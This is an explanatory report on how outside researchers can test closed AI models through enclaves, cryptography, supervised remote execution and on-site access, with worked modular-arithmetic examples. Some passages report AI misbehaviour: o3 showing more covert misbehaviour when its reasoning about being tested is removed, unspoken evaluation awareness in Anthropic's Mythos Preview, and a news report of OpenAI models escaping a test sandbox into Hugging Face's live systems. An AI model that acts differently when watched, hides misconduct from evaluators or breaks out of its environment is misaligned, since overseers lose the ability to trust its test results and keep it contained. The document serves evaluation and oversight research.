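# Secure computation for outside research on closed AI models

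## What each side wants to keep secret, and the tools for it

Secure computation lets outside researchers test or study an AI model without receiving a copy of it. Companies let people use their most capable models through a website or a programming interface, but do not publish the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Governments, research institutes and independent auditors want to find out for themselves what these models can do, for example whether one would help someone make a chemical weapon. They often need to keep their test questions secret, because a test loses much of its value once the company has seen the questions. The methods for protecting both sides' secrets use protected hardware, cryptography, supervised code execution and statistical noise.

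### The parties and their secrets

The model owner holds the weights, the code, the training data and the logs of what users typed. The evaluator is the outside researcher or auditor who wants to run a test or an analysis. A compute host, often a cloud company, runs the machines. Sometimes a third party acts as an intermediary, hosting the computation, reviewing code or results, or checking the evidence for the owner and the evaluator. The host matters because whoever runs an unprotected computer can see everything on it. A dishonest host could also run a different program from the one its customer requested and return false results (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*). One organisation can fill two of these roles, as Google did in the pilot that paper describes, where it owned the model and supplied the cloud.

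A model's weights are its owner's main asset. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars and note that a theft would also worry governments, since a thief could use the model to cause harm. The owner also guards its methods, because a competitor would gain from seeing the model's architecture or inference code. The paper cites an estimate that better designs have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. Training data is expensive to assemble, may contain personal material, and can expose the owner to copyright claims. User logs contain the users' secrets rather than the owner's, and may include things people would tell a doctor.

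The evaluator most needs to keep the test questions secret, partly because some are dangerous in themselves (a good test of weapons knowledge contains weapons knowledge) and partly because a model that has trained on the questions can recite the answers. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the second effect. The researchers trained small language models on text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near those of a model trained on no copies up to about ten copies, then rose sharply at around 100. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics from them.

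The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and a single leaked copy barely changed the scores. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, though extra training on fresh text reduced the effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about repeated leaks than about a single leak. Leaks do seem to be common. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined.

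Evaluators may also want to hide how they test and grade models. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and changed their emission controls in response. An AI company would not need to detect a test this way, because it usually knows when one is under way and controls the system throughout.

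### Why the two ordinary routes fail

The usual way to test a closed model is through its owner's programming interface (API), which means every question reaches the owner's machines as readable text. The owner may promise not to log the questions, but an evaluator cannot check that the promise is kept. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written from Google's side, says that such promises and contracts have long kept outside test questions confidential. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, were wary enough to run OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withhold the fully private set. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data.

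The interface also limits what the evaluator can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access:

- Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or part of its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer).
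- White-box access means full access to the internals, including activations and gradients, which show how a change to each weight would alter the result.

Deeper access allows better tests but also reveals more about the model. With word probabilities, for instance, an evaluator can estimate a model's success rate directly instead of asking the same question many times. However, researchers have also used these probabilities to work out the width of a commercial model's internal layers, and white-box signals might allow someone to reconstruct parts of the weights. In January 2026, outside evaluators still mostly had black-box access.

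Papers define the three terms differently. Charnock and colleagues count seeing the model's written-out reasoning as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as grey-box and adds a category, "outside-the-box", for training data, source code, logs and documents. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having the logs and prompts of a deployed system but none of the model's internals. A contract between an owner and an evaluator should therefore list the signals it covers.

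Alternatively, the owner can hand over the weights. The evaluator can then run the test on its own machines, out of the owner's sight, with white-box access. But the owner has given away a copy of its most valuable property and must trust the evaluator's security as well as its honesty. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading closed model to keep a test secret. The non-profit OpenMined, which makes software for confidential testing, describes the same choice in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026), where one side or the other has to accept the risk. Google and OpenMined both have a remedy to promote, but the problem is clear without relying on their accounts.

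### The argument for secrecy in both directions

Much of the earlier work on outside access tried to protect only the model owner. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the evaluator's secrets need protection too, and they use sets to define the problem. Let $P_M$ be what the owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap, $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$. Similarly, let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner requires from the evaluator. The privacy problem is mutual if $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$ as well.

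The first overlap is the model's internals, which evaluators want to see and owners want to keep secret. The second is the test questions. An owner doesn't strictly need to read them, but does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and not, for example, extracting the model or collecting instructions for making weapons. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but that reveals the questions the evaluator wants to keep secret.

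Bucknall and colleagues therefore conclude that a result is hard to trust unless both sides have protection, and that existing practice neglects the evaluator's. Several technical proposals neglect it too. One has the owner read and approve all the audit code, and two others use cryptographic proofs but assume that the owner sees the whole audit. Evaluators also have little power to bargain for protection, because testing is mostly voluntary and an owner who dislikes their terms can refuse. The criticism of existing practice has become somewhat weaker since 2025, now that Isaac and colleagues have reported a test in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights.

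One objection to secret tests is that secrecy makes it harder for anyone to judge whether the test was any good. Bucknall and colleagues accept this in part and suggest accrediting evaluators, or matching the degree of secrecy to the sensitivity of the subject. The other objection is that owners know their models best and could help. After the evaluator now called METR audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. The reply is that the owner can share what it knows about the model without learning what the test contains, though evaluators will have to rediscover some things the owner already knew. That seems right for a fixed list of questions but is less convincing for open-ended probing, where the most useful advice may depend on what the evaluator has just tried.

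A trusted intermediary who sees everything would resolve the conflict without new technology. But owners would have to give up some control, and both sides would need a reason to trust the intermediary.

### Structured transparency and its five parts

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) treats that last difficulty as one instance of a general pattern. Its framework, structured transparency, involves deciding who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge, and then looking for ways to enforce those decisions. Three problems make this hard. The copy problem is that whoever receives a copy of some information can do anything with it. The bundling problem is that it is often hard to share one fact without sharing others, as when a driver's licence shows a name and address to prove an age. The recursive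 oversight problem is that an overseer brought in to fix the first two becomes a new party who knows too much. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the edit problem, which is that a recipient cannot tell whether the sender altered the information before sharing it.

The framework divides the task into five parts. To illustrate them, suppose an institute has written 300 secret questions about making toxic chemicals to ask a closed model. The institute plans to publish only the share of questions on which the model gave real help.

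*Input privacy* means that a party can process information without being able to read it. Here the model has to process the questions without the owner or the cloud company seeing them, and the institute has to use the weights without seeing them.

*Output privacy* means that whoever receives the result cannot work out the inputs from it. An answer about a particular ingredient usually names the ingredient, so an owner who received the full answers could reconstruct many of the questions. The institute could learn about the model's architecture if it received the probability of every word. Neither side can learn much from the single published number.

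*Input verification* assures each side of where the inputs came from and what they are. The institute wants to know that it is testing the version the public will use and not a more cautious stand-in. The owner wants to know that the 300 questions are about chemistry and that nobody has designed them to extract the model.

Both sides need *output verification* to confirm that the score came from running all 300 questions through that model and marking the answers with the agreed code, and that nobody edited the score afterwards.

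*Flow governance* determines who can change the arrangement, such as whether the owner can stop the test when the score starts to look bad, or whether the institute can add another 50 questions or release the answers to a ministry. In the system Trask and colleagues built for the 2026 pilot, code runs only when both sides have approved it. The party that rents the protected machine can switch it off but has no other special power.

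These aims conflict, since the simplest way to verify the questions is to read them. Some projects don't need all five parts. Trask and colleagues give the example of pooling household electricity data, where verification is probably unnecessary because nobody gains by submitting false figures. The chemistry test needs all five, because the owner has an obvious interest in a reassuring score.

### The tools and the parts they serve

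Bluemke and colleagues match the main cryptographic, hardware and statistical tools to the five parts. Remote execution and output checks also fit the scheme, though they depend on people's judgement as much as on technology.

| Tool | What it is | Part it serves | What it leaves open in the chemistry test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave (trusted execution environment) | A part of a computer whose memory the hardware isolates and encrypts. The design aims to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering what is inside. | Input privacy | The software inside could itself send the questions out. |
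| Attestation | A signed report from the hardware stating which software is running in an enclave. Each side compares it with the software it agreed to. | Output verification | The report identifies the program; it does not show that the weights are those of the public model. |
| Secure multi-party computation | Cryptographic methods by which parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The parties have to exchange a great many messages. | Input privacy, flow governance | The result may still reveal the inputs. |
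| Homomorphic encryption | Encryption that allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. The institute could send locked questions and get locked answers back, but the computation is very heavy. | Input privacy | The owner could run a different model. |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof that a statement is true, such as that a computation was correct, which reveals nothing else. An owner could use one to show that a score came from a particular model without revealing the weights. | Input verification, output verification | The owner may still see the questions while running the test. |
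| Remote execution | The evaluator sends code to where the private asset is and receives only approved results. To write the code, the evaluator practises on a mock asset, a fabricated stand-in with the same format. | Input privacy for the owner, flow governance | An owner who reads the code before approving it may read the questions too. |
| Output check | A review, by people or software, of results before they leave the protected environment. | Output privacy | The reviewer sees the results and can miss a hidden leak. |
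| Differential privacy | A mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any released result. The privacy budget, epsilon, sets the limit: a smaller number means stronger privacy and more noise. | Output privacy | It hides nothing from whoever runs the computation. Its main use is for releases from user logs and datasets. |

An enclave with attestation covers more of the chemistry test than any other pairing, but it still falls well short. It protects a customer from the cloud company, whereas the institute and the owner also need protection from each other. They could get that protection by both reading all the code before it runs, but the owner's inference code and the institute's marking code may also be secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts, as long as the hidden code calls only approved operations that cannot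 send data out. The protection then depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for it to hold. This includes the chip maker's own closed code.

Even a flawless enclave would release whatever the approved program output, so output privacy needs separate attention. "No single PET [privacy-enhancing technology] will serve as a panacea", Trask and colleagues wrote in 2020. For the chemistry test, the institute and the owner would probably need an enclave to hide the questions and weights, attestation to confirm the program, some evidence that the weights are the public model's, a check on the score before it is released, and a rule that both must approve any change.

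## Working out what access a research question needs

The score in the chemistry test depends only on the model's answers, so the institute doesn't need to look inside the model. It would have to read activations to learn whether the model had recognised the test, and search the training data to learn where the model learned its chemistry. Before choosing a technology, an evaluator should write down what the study needs to read and change, what has to leave the protected environment, and how often a person must look at results before deciding what to do next.

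A remote protected environment, such as an enclave or a supervised server, suits a study that researchers can plan in advance and that produces a small result, but it works poorly when they need to check intermediate results often.

### What each kind of study touches

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) is an early study of what access researchers use, based on 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. In nearly half of the papers, the researchers or their employer had built the model under study. Only six papers relied on a programming interface alone, and five of those were evaluations. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works inside, relied on an interface alone. Seven interviewees, all mainly at universities, said that access largely determined which projects they took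 on.

The table rates how well a remote protected environment can serve the main kinds of research.

| Research | What it must touch | How well a remote environment serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on a private benchmark | The model's answers | Well |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each possible next word | Well |
| Reading activations | Intermediate values inside the model | Well for a planned measurement, partly for exploration |
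| Steering | Activations, which the researcher changes as the model runs | Well for a planned experiment, partly for exploration |
| Gradients | The effect of each weight on a result | Partly |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | A private copy of the weights | Partly |
| Searching training data | The dataset, or an index of it | Well for counts, hardly for browsing |
| Studying user logs | People's conversations with the model | Partly for statistics, hardly for close reading |
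| Long agent tests with tools | The model, software tools and often a network | Hardly, or partly if the test is self-contained |

A private benchmark is the easiest case because both sides can agree beforehand on the code to run and the score to release. Token probabilities are nearly as easy, as long as the evaluator's code converts them into a success rate and releases only that.

A researcher often doesn't need to see a model's activations to experiment on them. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that detects some feature of the model's internal state, without viewing the values it trains on. They can also switch off part of a model and observe the effect without knowing what values were there. Steering works similarly. The researcher strengthens or suppresses a pattern in the activations, such as one linked to refusing requests, and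 then scores the text the model produces. Software for running such experiments remotely already exists.

Gradients are harder to provide. A full set contains one number for every weight, which reveals too much for the owner to release. Researchers often use gradients to search for an input that makes the model misbehave, and the owner can then release only that input. But the software that serves a model to customers usually only runs it forwards, so someone has to build the part that computes gradients.

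Fine-tuning can show whether safety training has hidden an ability without removing it. The altered copy can stay on the owner's machines, and some owners already let customers fine-tune models this way. But training rarely works on the first attempt, so the evaluator has to look at samples, adjust the data and try again. If the training succeeds, the owner may end up with a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

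For training data, Bucknall and Trager suggest allowing a limited number of queries to check whether a particular string of text is present. The institute could use these to check for a known recipe, but not to discover an unexpected kind of document, because it wouldn't know what to search for. User logs raise the same difficulty and also involve a duty to the users. Code can count how many conversations mention medicine, and differential privacy can protect the published counts, but a study of why people confide in a model probably requires someone to read what they wrote. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends crowdsourcing usage information, which avoids the need for the owner's logs, though volunteers may not be typical users.

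Long agent tests are the least suited to a protected environment. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, sometimes for hours, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A protected environment closes off outside connections, which a realistic agent test often needs. A reviewer who approves the test code also cannot know what the agent will do with it. In August 2026, IT Brief New Zealand reported that several OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test that includes its own simulated websites and files is easier to manage.

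### Work that needs frequent looks

Open-ended exploration is difficult with any kind of material, because each look at the raw material is an output that somebody has to approve. A researcher might notice an odd reply, read fifty similar ones, check the activations at a particular word and then want to see something else. If a study needs 40 looks, each depending on the one before, and the owner takes a working day to approve each one, the approvals alone take eight weeks. Practising on a mock asset doesn't help much, because fabricated data has the right format but lacks the unexpected results that exploration is meant to find.

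The owner could approve categories of output in advance, such as summary statistics, and save human review for text. It could also let the researcher read raw material in a supervised room, which Charnock and colleagues note is routine in other industries. That arrangement depends on trusting the researcher, who sees the secrets.

Missing background information can also spoil a study with good technical access. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then learned after publication that the company had not used that method on it. An evaluator should therefore ask for an exact model version and a description of its training, as well as signals from inside the model.

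### Models that recognise a test

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that sampling a model's answers was enough for many evaluations but might not be for future models. In 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* that sampling is no longer enough for tests of deception and loss of control. Their concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and change its behaviour accordingly. A deceptive model with this ability could do well on a private benchmark and still misbehave after release.

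The clearest evidence is an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An ordinary test of o3 would therefore have made it look better behaved than it was.

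Reading the chain of thought may not reveal the problem. In Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, the written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 0.8% of the time, while activation-based methods found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. These methods are new, and a probe can respond to something other than what its designers intended, so the gap is more convincing than the exact figures.

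Apollo asks for unedited chains of thought, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company steers its model to make it treat a test as real use, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, they should get whatever access the company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

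This is a good case for going beyond black-box access, though Apollo would benefit from the access it requests. The case for granting everything people call white-box access is weaker. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning and the Mythos analysis required access to activations, but an evaluator doesn't need to hold the weights for either. Apollo suggests using "protected and isolated evaluation environments" for sensitive work.

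### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

An evaluator also has to describe its needs in terms the owner will recognise. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. This may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the code doesn't define the access each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to match these terms, covering information and time as well as the model itself.

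| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including chains of thought, versions from partway through training, versions without refusal training, and a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the filters |
| Information | Broad topics in the training data, system prompt (the owner's standing instructions), safety measures | Tool settings, detailed account of the owner's own test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
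| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Reading of "appropriate" | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Release decisions that depend on the result |

The match between levels and standards is the researchers' own interpretation, and they say that following best practice or the state of the art does not necessarily satisfy the Code. Even AL1 was more access than some evaluators had received. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week each. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

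The levels are useful for opening a negotiation but too coarse to use in a contract. Charnock and colleagues' general scheme counts viewing activations as grey-box access, but their grey-box level, AL2, does not include them. Apollo's main request therefore falls between two levels. The scheme also does not include user logs, because it covers only tests for dangerous capabilities.

Owners can combine levels of access, and some kinds of access partly make up for others. For example, token probabilities help when the evaluator has little time. But documentation is a poor substitute for internal access when the evaluator is looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently.

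### What the owner risks

A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, looked at access from a security perspective. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts and three online workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI company staff. Google supported the project.

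The taskforce lists seven types of access and seven categories of risk. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the owner's methods to build a similar model. Manipulation means changing the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor, whereas a jailbreak gets past the model's safeguards without changing it. Access persistence means access continuing after it should have ended. The ratings also cover weaponisation, the use of the model to cause real harm, which the taskforce treats as a possible outcome of the other risks.

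A high rating (H) means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. Medium (M) means the access helps significantly, and low (L) means it helps only indirectly. A dash means the taskforce gave no rating. The table has eight rows because the taskforce rated training data and evaluation data separately.

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
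|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Reading internals | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Changing internals | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
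| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

Changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, with four high ratings. Fine-tuning and steering both require it, which is a good reason to confine them to a temporary copy. Reading internals rates high for theft, mainly because someone might steal the weights. An environment that lets code use activations but blocks the export of weights would remove much of that risk, and the taskforce recommends enclaves and "no-export environments" to guard against theft.

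The table works better as a checklist than as a scale, because Hurel and colleagues call its ratings indicative and some of them don't fit the surrounding text. The text describes querying and evaluation data as the least risky types of access overall, yet each has a high rating in the table and configuration has none. The text also lists stolen credentials as a risk of access to tools, which the table leaves unrated.

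The table covers only the harm that access might do. It has no column for dangers that evaluators miss because the owner refused access, or for the harm to evaluators whose questions leak to the owner. An owner that relied only on this table would tend to grant too little access.

### Putting people inside the company

In late 2026 two companies began to let selected outsiders work on their premises. One was Anthropic, whose *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are to see this unpublished material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that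 the six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's reports.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. It will also see unedited chains of thought and many past transcripts.

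Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but judged that the pilot fell short of the promise.

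A person on site can follow unexpected leads, question staff, and compare a company's practices with its documents. METR's earlier reviews show the value of this kind of evidence, although METR had no permanent place inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In another exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that others depend on procedures around the model, so a remote test of the finished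 model would miss them.

Submitted code running in an enclave can grade a model's answers to secret test questions without showing the questions to the model's owner, whereas Transluce's staff will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies. Code can also count things in user logs without anyone reading a conversation, which avoids the risk of an evaluator taking confidential information to a later job. Another evaluator can run the same code on the next model and compare the results. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stressed repeatable tests and evaluator expertise alongside access. The two approaches can be combined. An on-site evaluator who finds a worrying pattern in old transcripts could write a fixed test for it, which other evaluators could then run remotely.

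The main objection to embedded staff is that they may not be independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few people and has authority only for as long as Anthropic allows it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties are less of a concern when others can inspect and rerun an evaluator's code, but unless a law or contract prevents it, a model's owner can refuse to run that code as easily as it can end an embedded evaluator's access.

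## Choosing between protected hardware, cryptography and supervised remote execution

Once the owner and the evaluator have agreed what a study may access, they can run it in a hardware enclave, under cryptographic protection or by supervised remote execution. The choice depends mainly on whom each side will trust and on the size of the model, because cryptography is still far too slow for the largest models.

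### Whom each method requires the parties to trust

| Family | What the parties must trust | What stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | The chip maker, and the host's physical care of the machine | Whatever the approved program releases, and the size and timing of its traffic |
| Cryptography | The mathematics and, where several parties share the work, their promise not to pool what they hold | The result, usually the model's architecture and the length of each question, and whether the owner used the right model |
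| Supervised remote execution | The owner's staff and the rules they follow | The evaluator's questions and code, which the owner can read, and the honesty of the result |

Supervised remote execution protects the owner much better than the evaluator, but its advantage is the depth of analysis it allows. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any analysis on a model without copying its weights. Remote execution can provide this access at normal speed, so it suits work on activations and gradients. Tlaie and Farrell recommend combining technical protection with supervised on-site work and contracts. An evaluator who relies on the owner's staff certainly needs the contract, since no technology stops those staff from keeping a copy of the evaluator's questions.

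Most cryptographic systems for running language models and similar networks are not designed to stop a model's owner from cheating. Of the 62 that Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, 55 assume that every party is "semi-honest", meaning that it follows the agreed steps and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. Only four protect against a party that cheats. This matters because one of an evaluator's main worries is that the owner will swap in a more cautious model to get a better score. Zero-knowledge proofs can address this, but they require extra computation.

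The promise not to pool information is easier to trust when the owner and the evaluator do the computing themselves, because each could collude only by giving up its own secret. If they hire two or three outside companies instead, each side has to trust that the other can't persuade those companies to combine what they hold. The evaluator also still needs the owner's cooperation, because, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out, every cryptographic method requires the model's provider to run the protocol.

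### Secure multi-party computation

Many of these systems use additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts that add up to it. The arithmetic is modular, so the numbers wrap around to 0. For example, 96 + 1 equals 0 modulo 97.

Suppose the owner wants to hide a weight of 7. It picks a random number, 60, for the first party and gives the second party 44, because 60 + 44 = 104, and 104 − 97 = 7. A party that sees only its own share learns nothing about the weight, because every value from 0 to 96 is still equally possible.

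The parties can now multiply the hidden weight by a public 5 without communicating. The first computes 5 × 60 = 300, which is 9 modulo 97. The second computes 5 × 44 = 220, which is 26. The new shares add up to 35, the right answer. To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its own shares of them, also without communicating.

It gets harder if the 5 is also secret, perhaps because it comes from the evaluator's question. Call the weight $x = x_1 + x_2$ and the question's number $y = y_1 + y_2$, where the first party holds $x_1$ and $y_1$ and the second holds $x_2$ and $y_2$. Their product is

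$$xy = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2.$$

The two middle terms each combine a share from one party with a share from the other, so neither party can compute them alone.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, a set of three random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $c = ab$. Someone prepares the triple beforehand and splits each number between the parties. Take $a = 20$, $b = 30$ and $c = 18$, since 600 is 18 modulo 97. The parties exchange just enough to learn $d = x - a$, which is 7 − 20 or 84, and $e = y - b$, which is 5 − 30 or 72. These reveal nothing about 7 or 5, because neither party knows $a$ or $b$. The product is then

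$$xy = c + db + ea + de = 18 + 95 + 82 + 34 = 229 \equiv 35 \pmod{97}.$$

Each party works out its own share of the first three terms, and one of them adds $de$. Nobody has seen the 7, the 5 or the 35. The parties can't use the same masks twice, because subtracting two published numbers that have the same mask reveals the difference between the secrets (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026, *FuseFSS*). A model performs billions of multiplications, so the parties need an enormous supply of fresh random numbers.

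The parties can bundle all the multiplications in a large matrix into a single exchange of messages, but the non-linear steps of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, are harder. One of these steps, softmax, turns a list of scores into proportions using exponentials and division. Others compare numbers with a threshold, but a party whose share is 60 can't tell whether the secret is large or small, because the shares wrap around. The parties therefore need special procedures with many rounds of messages, and each round has to wait for the one before. In ordinary computing the matrix multiplications take most of the effort, but Das and colleagues found that under cryptography the non-linear steps do.

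A newer technique, function secret sharing, moves much of this work to a preparation stage. A dealer creates keys in advance, and each party can then evaluate a comparison with few messages. FuseFSS uses this technique and ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA, the previous best system of its kind, with keys 20% to 24% smaller. These gains are useful but small compared with the slowdowns that remain.

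### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, one party can do all the computing. In a model test, the evaluator encrypts its question and keeps the key, the owner runs the model on the encrypted question, and the evaluator decrypts the answer.

A toy version, again modulo 97, shows how this is possible. Suppose the evaluator has the key 12 and wants to encrypt 7. It picks a random number, 30, and computes 30 × 12 + 7 = 367, which is 76 modulo 97. It sends the owner the pair (30, 76). The owner multiplies both numbers by one of its weights, 5, and returns (53, 89). To decrypt, the evaluator multiplies 53 by its key, which gives 54, and subtracts that from 89. The result is 35, which is 5 × 7, and the owner never learned the 7.

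This toy is easy to break, since anyone who knew what one pair contained could work out the key. Real schemes use long lists of numbers and add a small random error to each, which makes finding the key extremely hard. Most recent work on language models uses a scheme called CKKS. Each multiplication in CKKS uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further work, until a slow operation called bootstrapping restores it. *Cerium* (2025) reports 5,890 bootstraps for a single 128-token prompt on Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

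CKKS can only add and multiply, so programmers have to replace exponentials and division with polynomials accurate over a limited range. A wider range or greater accuracy requires a longer polynomial, which takes more time to compute. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the ranges using general text and adds safety margins because some inputs may fall outside those ranges.

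Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 40 approximate the original model, 14 modify it and only seven compute it exactly. These differences matter for safety research because test questions are often deliberately unusual. An evaluator would need to show that the encrypted version behaves like the released one, for example by running both on questions that aren't secret.

Homomorphic encryption needs little communication and no second computing party. But the owner's weights sit unencrypted on the machine that runs the computation, and Fan and colleagues do not try to protect them. The owner would therefore have to use its own machines or a host it trusts.

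### Speed and scale

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest recent result with homomorphic encryption, which took 21.6 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B on eight graphics processors (GPUs). The table compares this with other leading results. Das and colleagues collected the figures for the last four systems.

| System | Method | Model size | Hardware | Time | Data sent |
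|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE (2026) | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 8 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 s to the first token | Encrypted prompt and answer, plus keys |
| TurboFHE (2026) | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 1 H100 GPU | 94.5 s to the first token | As above |
| Fan and colleagues (2026) | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 1 H100 GPU | 366.4 s to the first token | As above |
| Cerium (2025) | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 8 B200 GPUs | 43 s to the first token | As above |
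| NEXUS (2025) | Homomorphic | 7–13 billion | 4 A100 GPUs | 52 s per token in batches of 32, about 28 minutes singly | As above |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Mixed, two parties | 7 billion | Ordinary processors | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token |
| SIGMA (2024) | Multi-party, with a dealer | 7–13 billion | GPUs | 23–38 s per token, without preparation | 12–19 GB per token, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| PUMA (2023) | Multi-party, three parties | 7 billion | Fast local network | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB per token |

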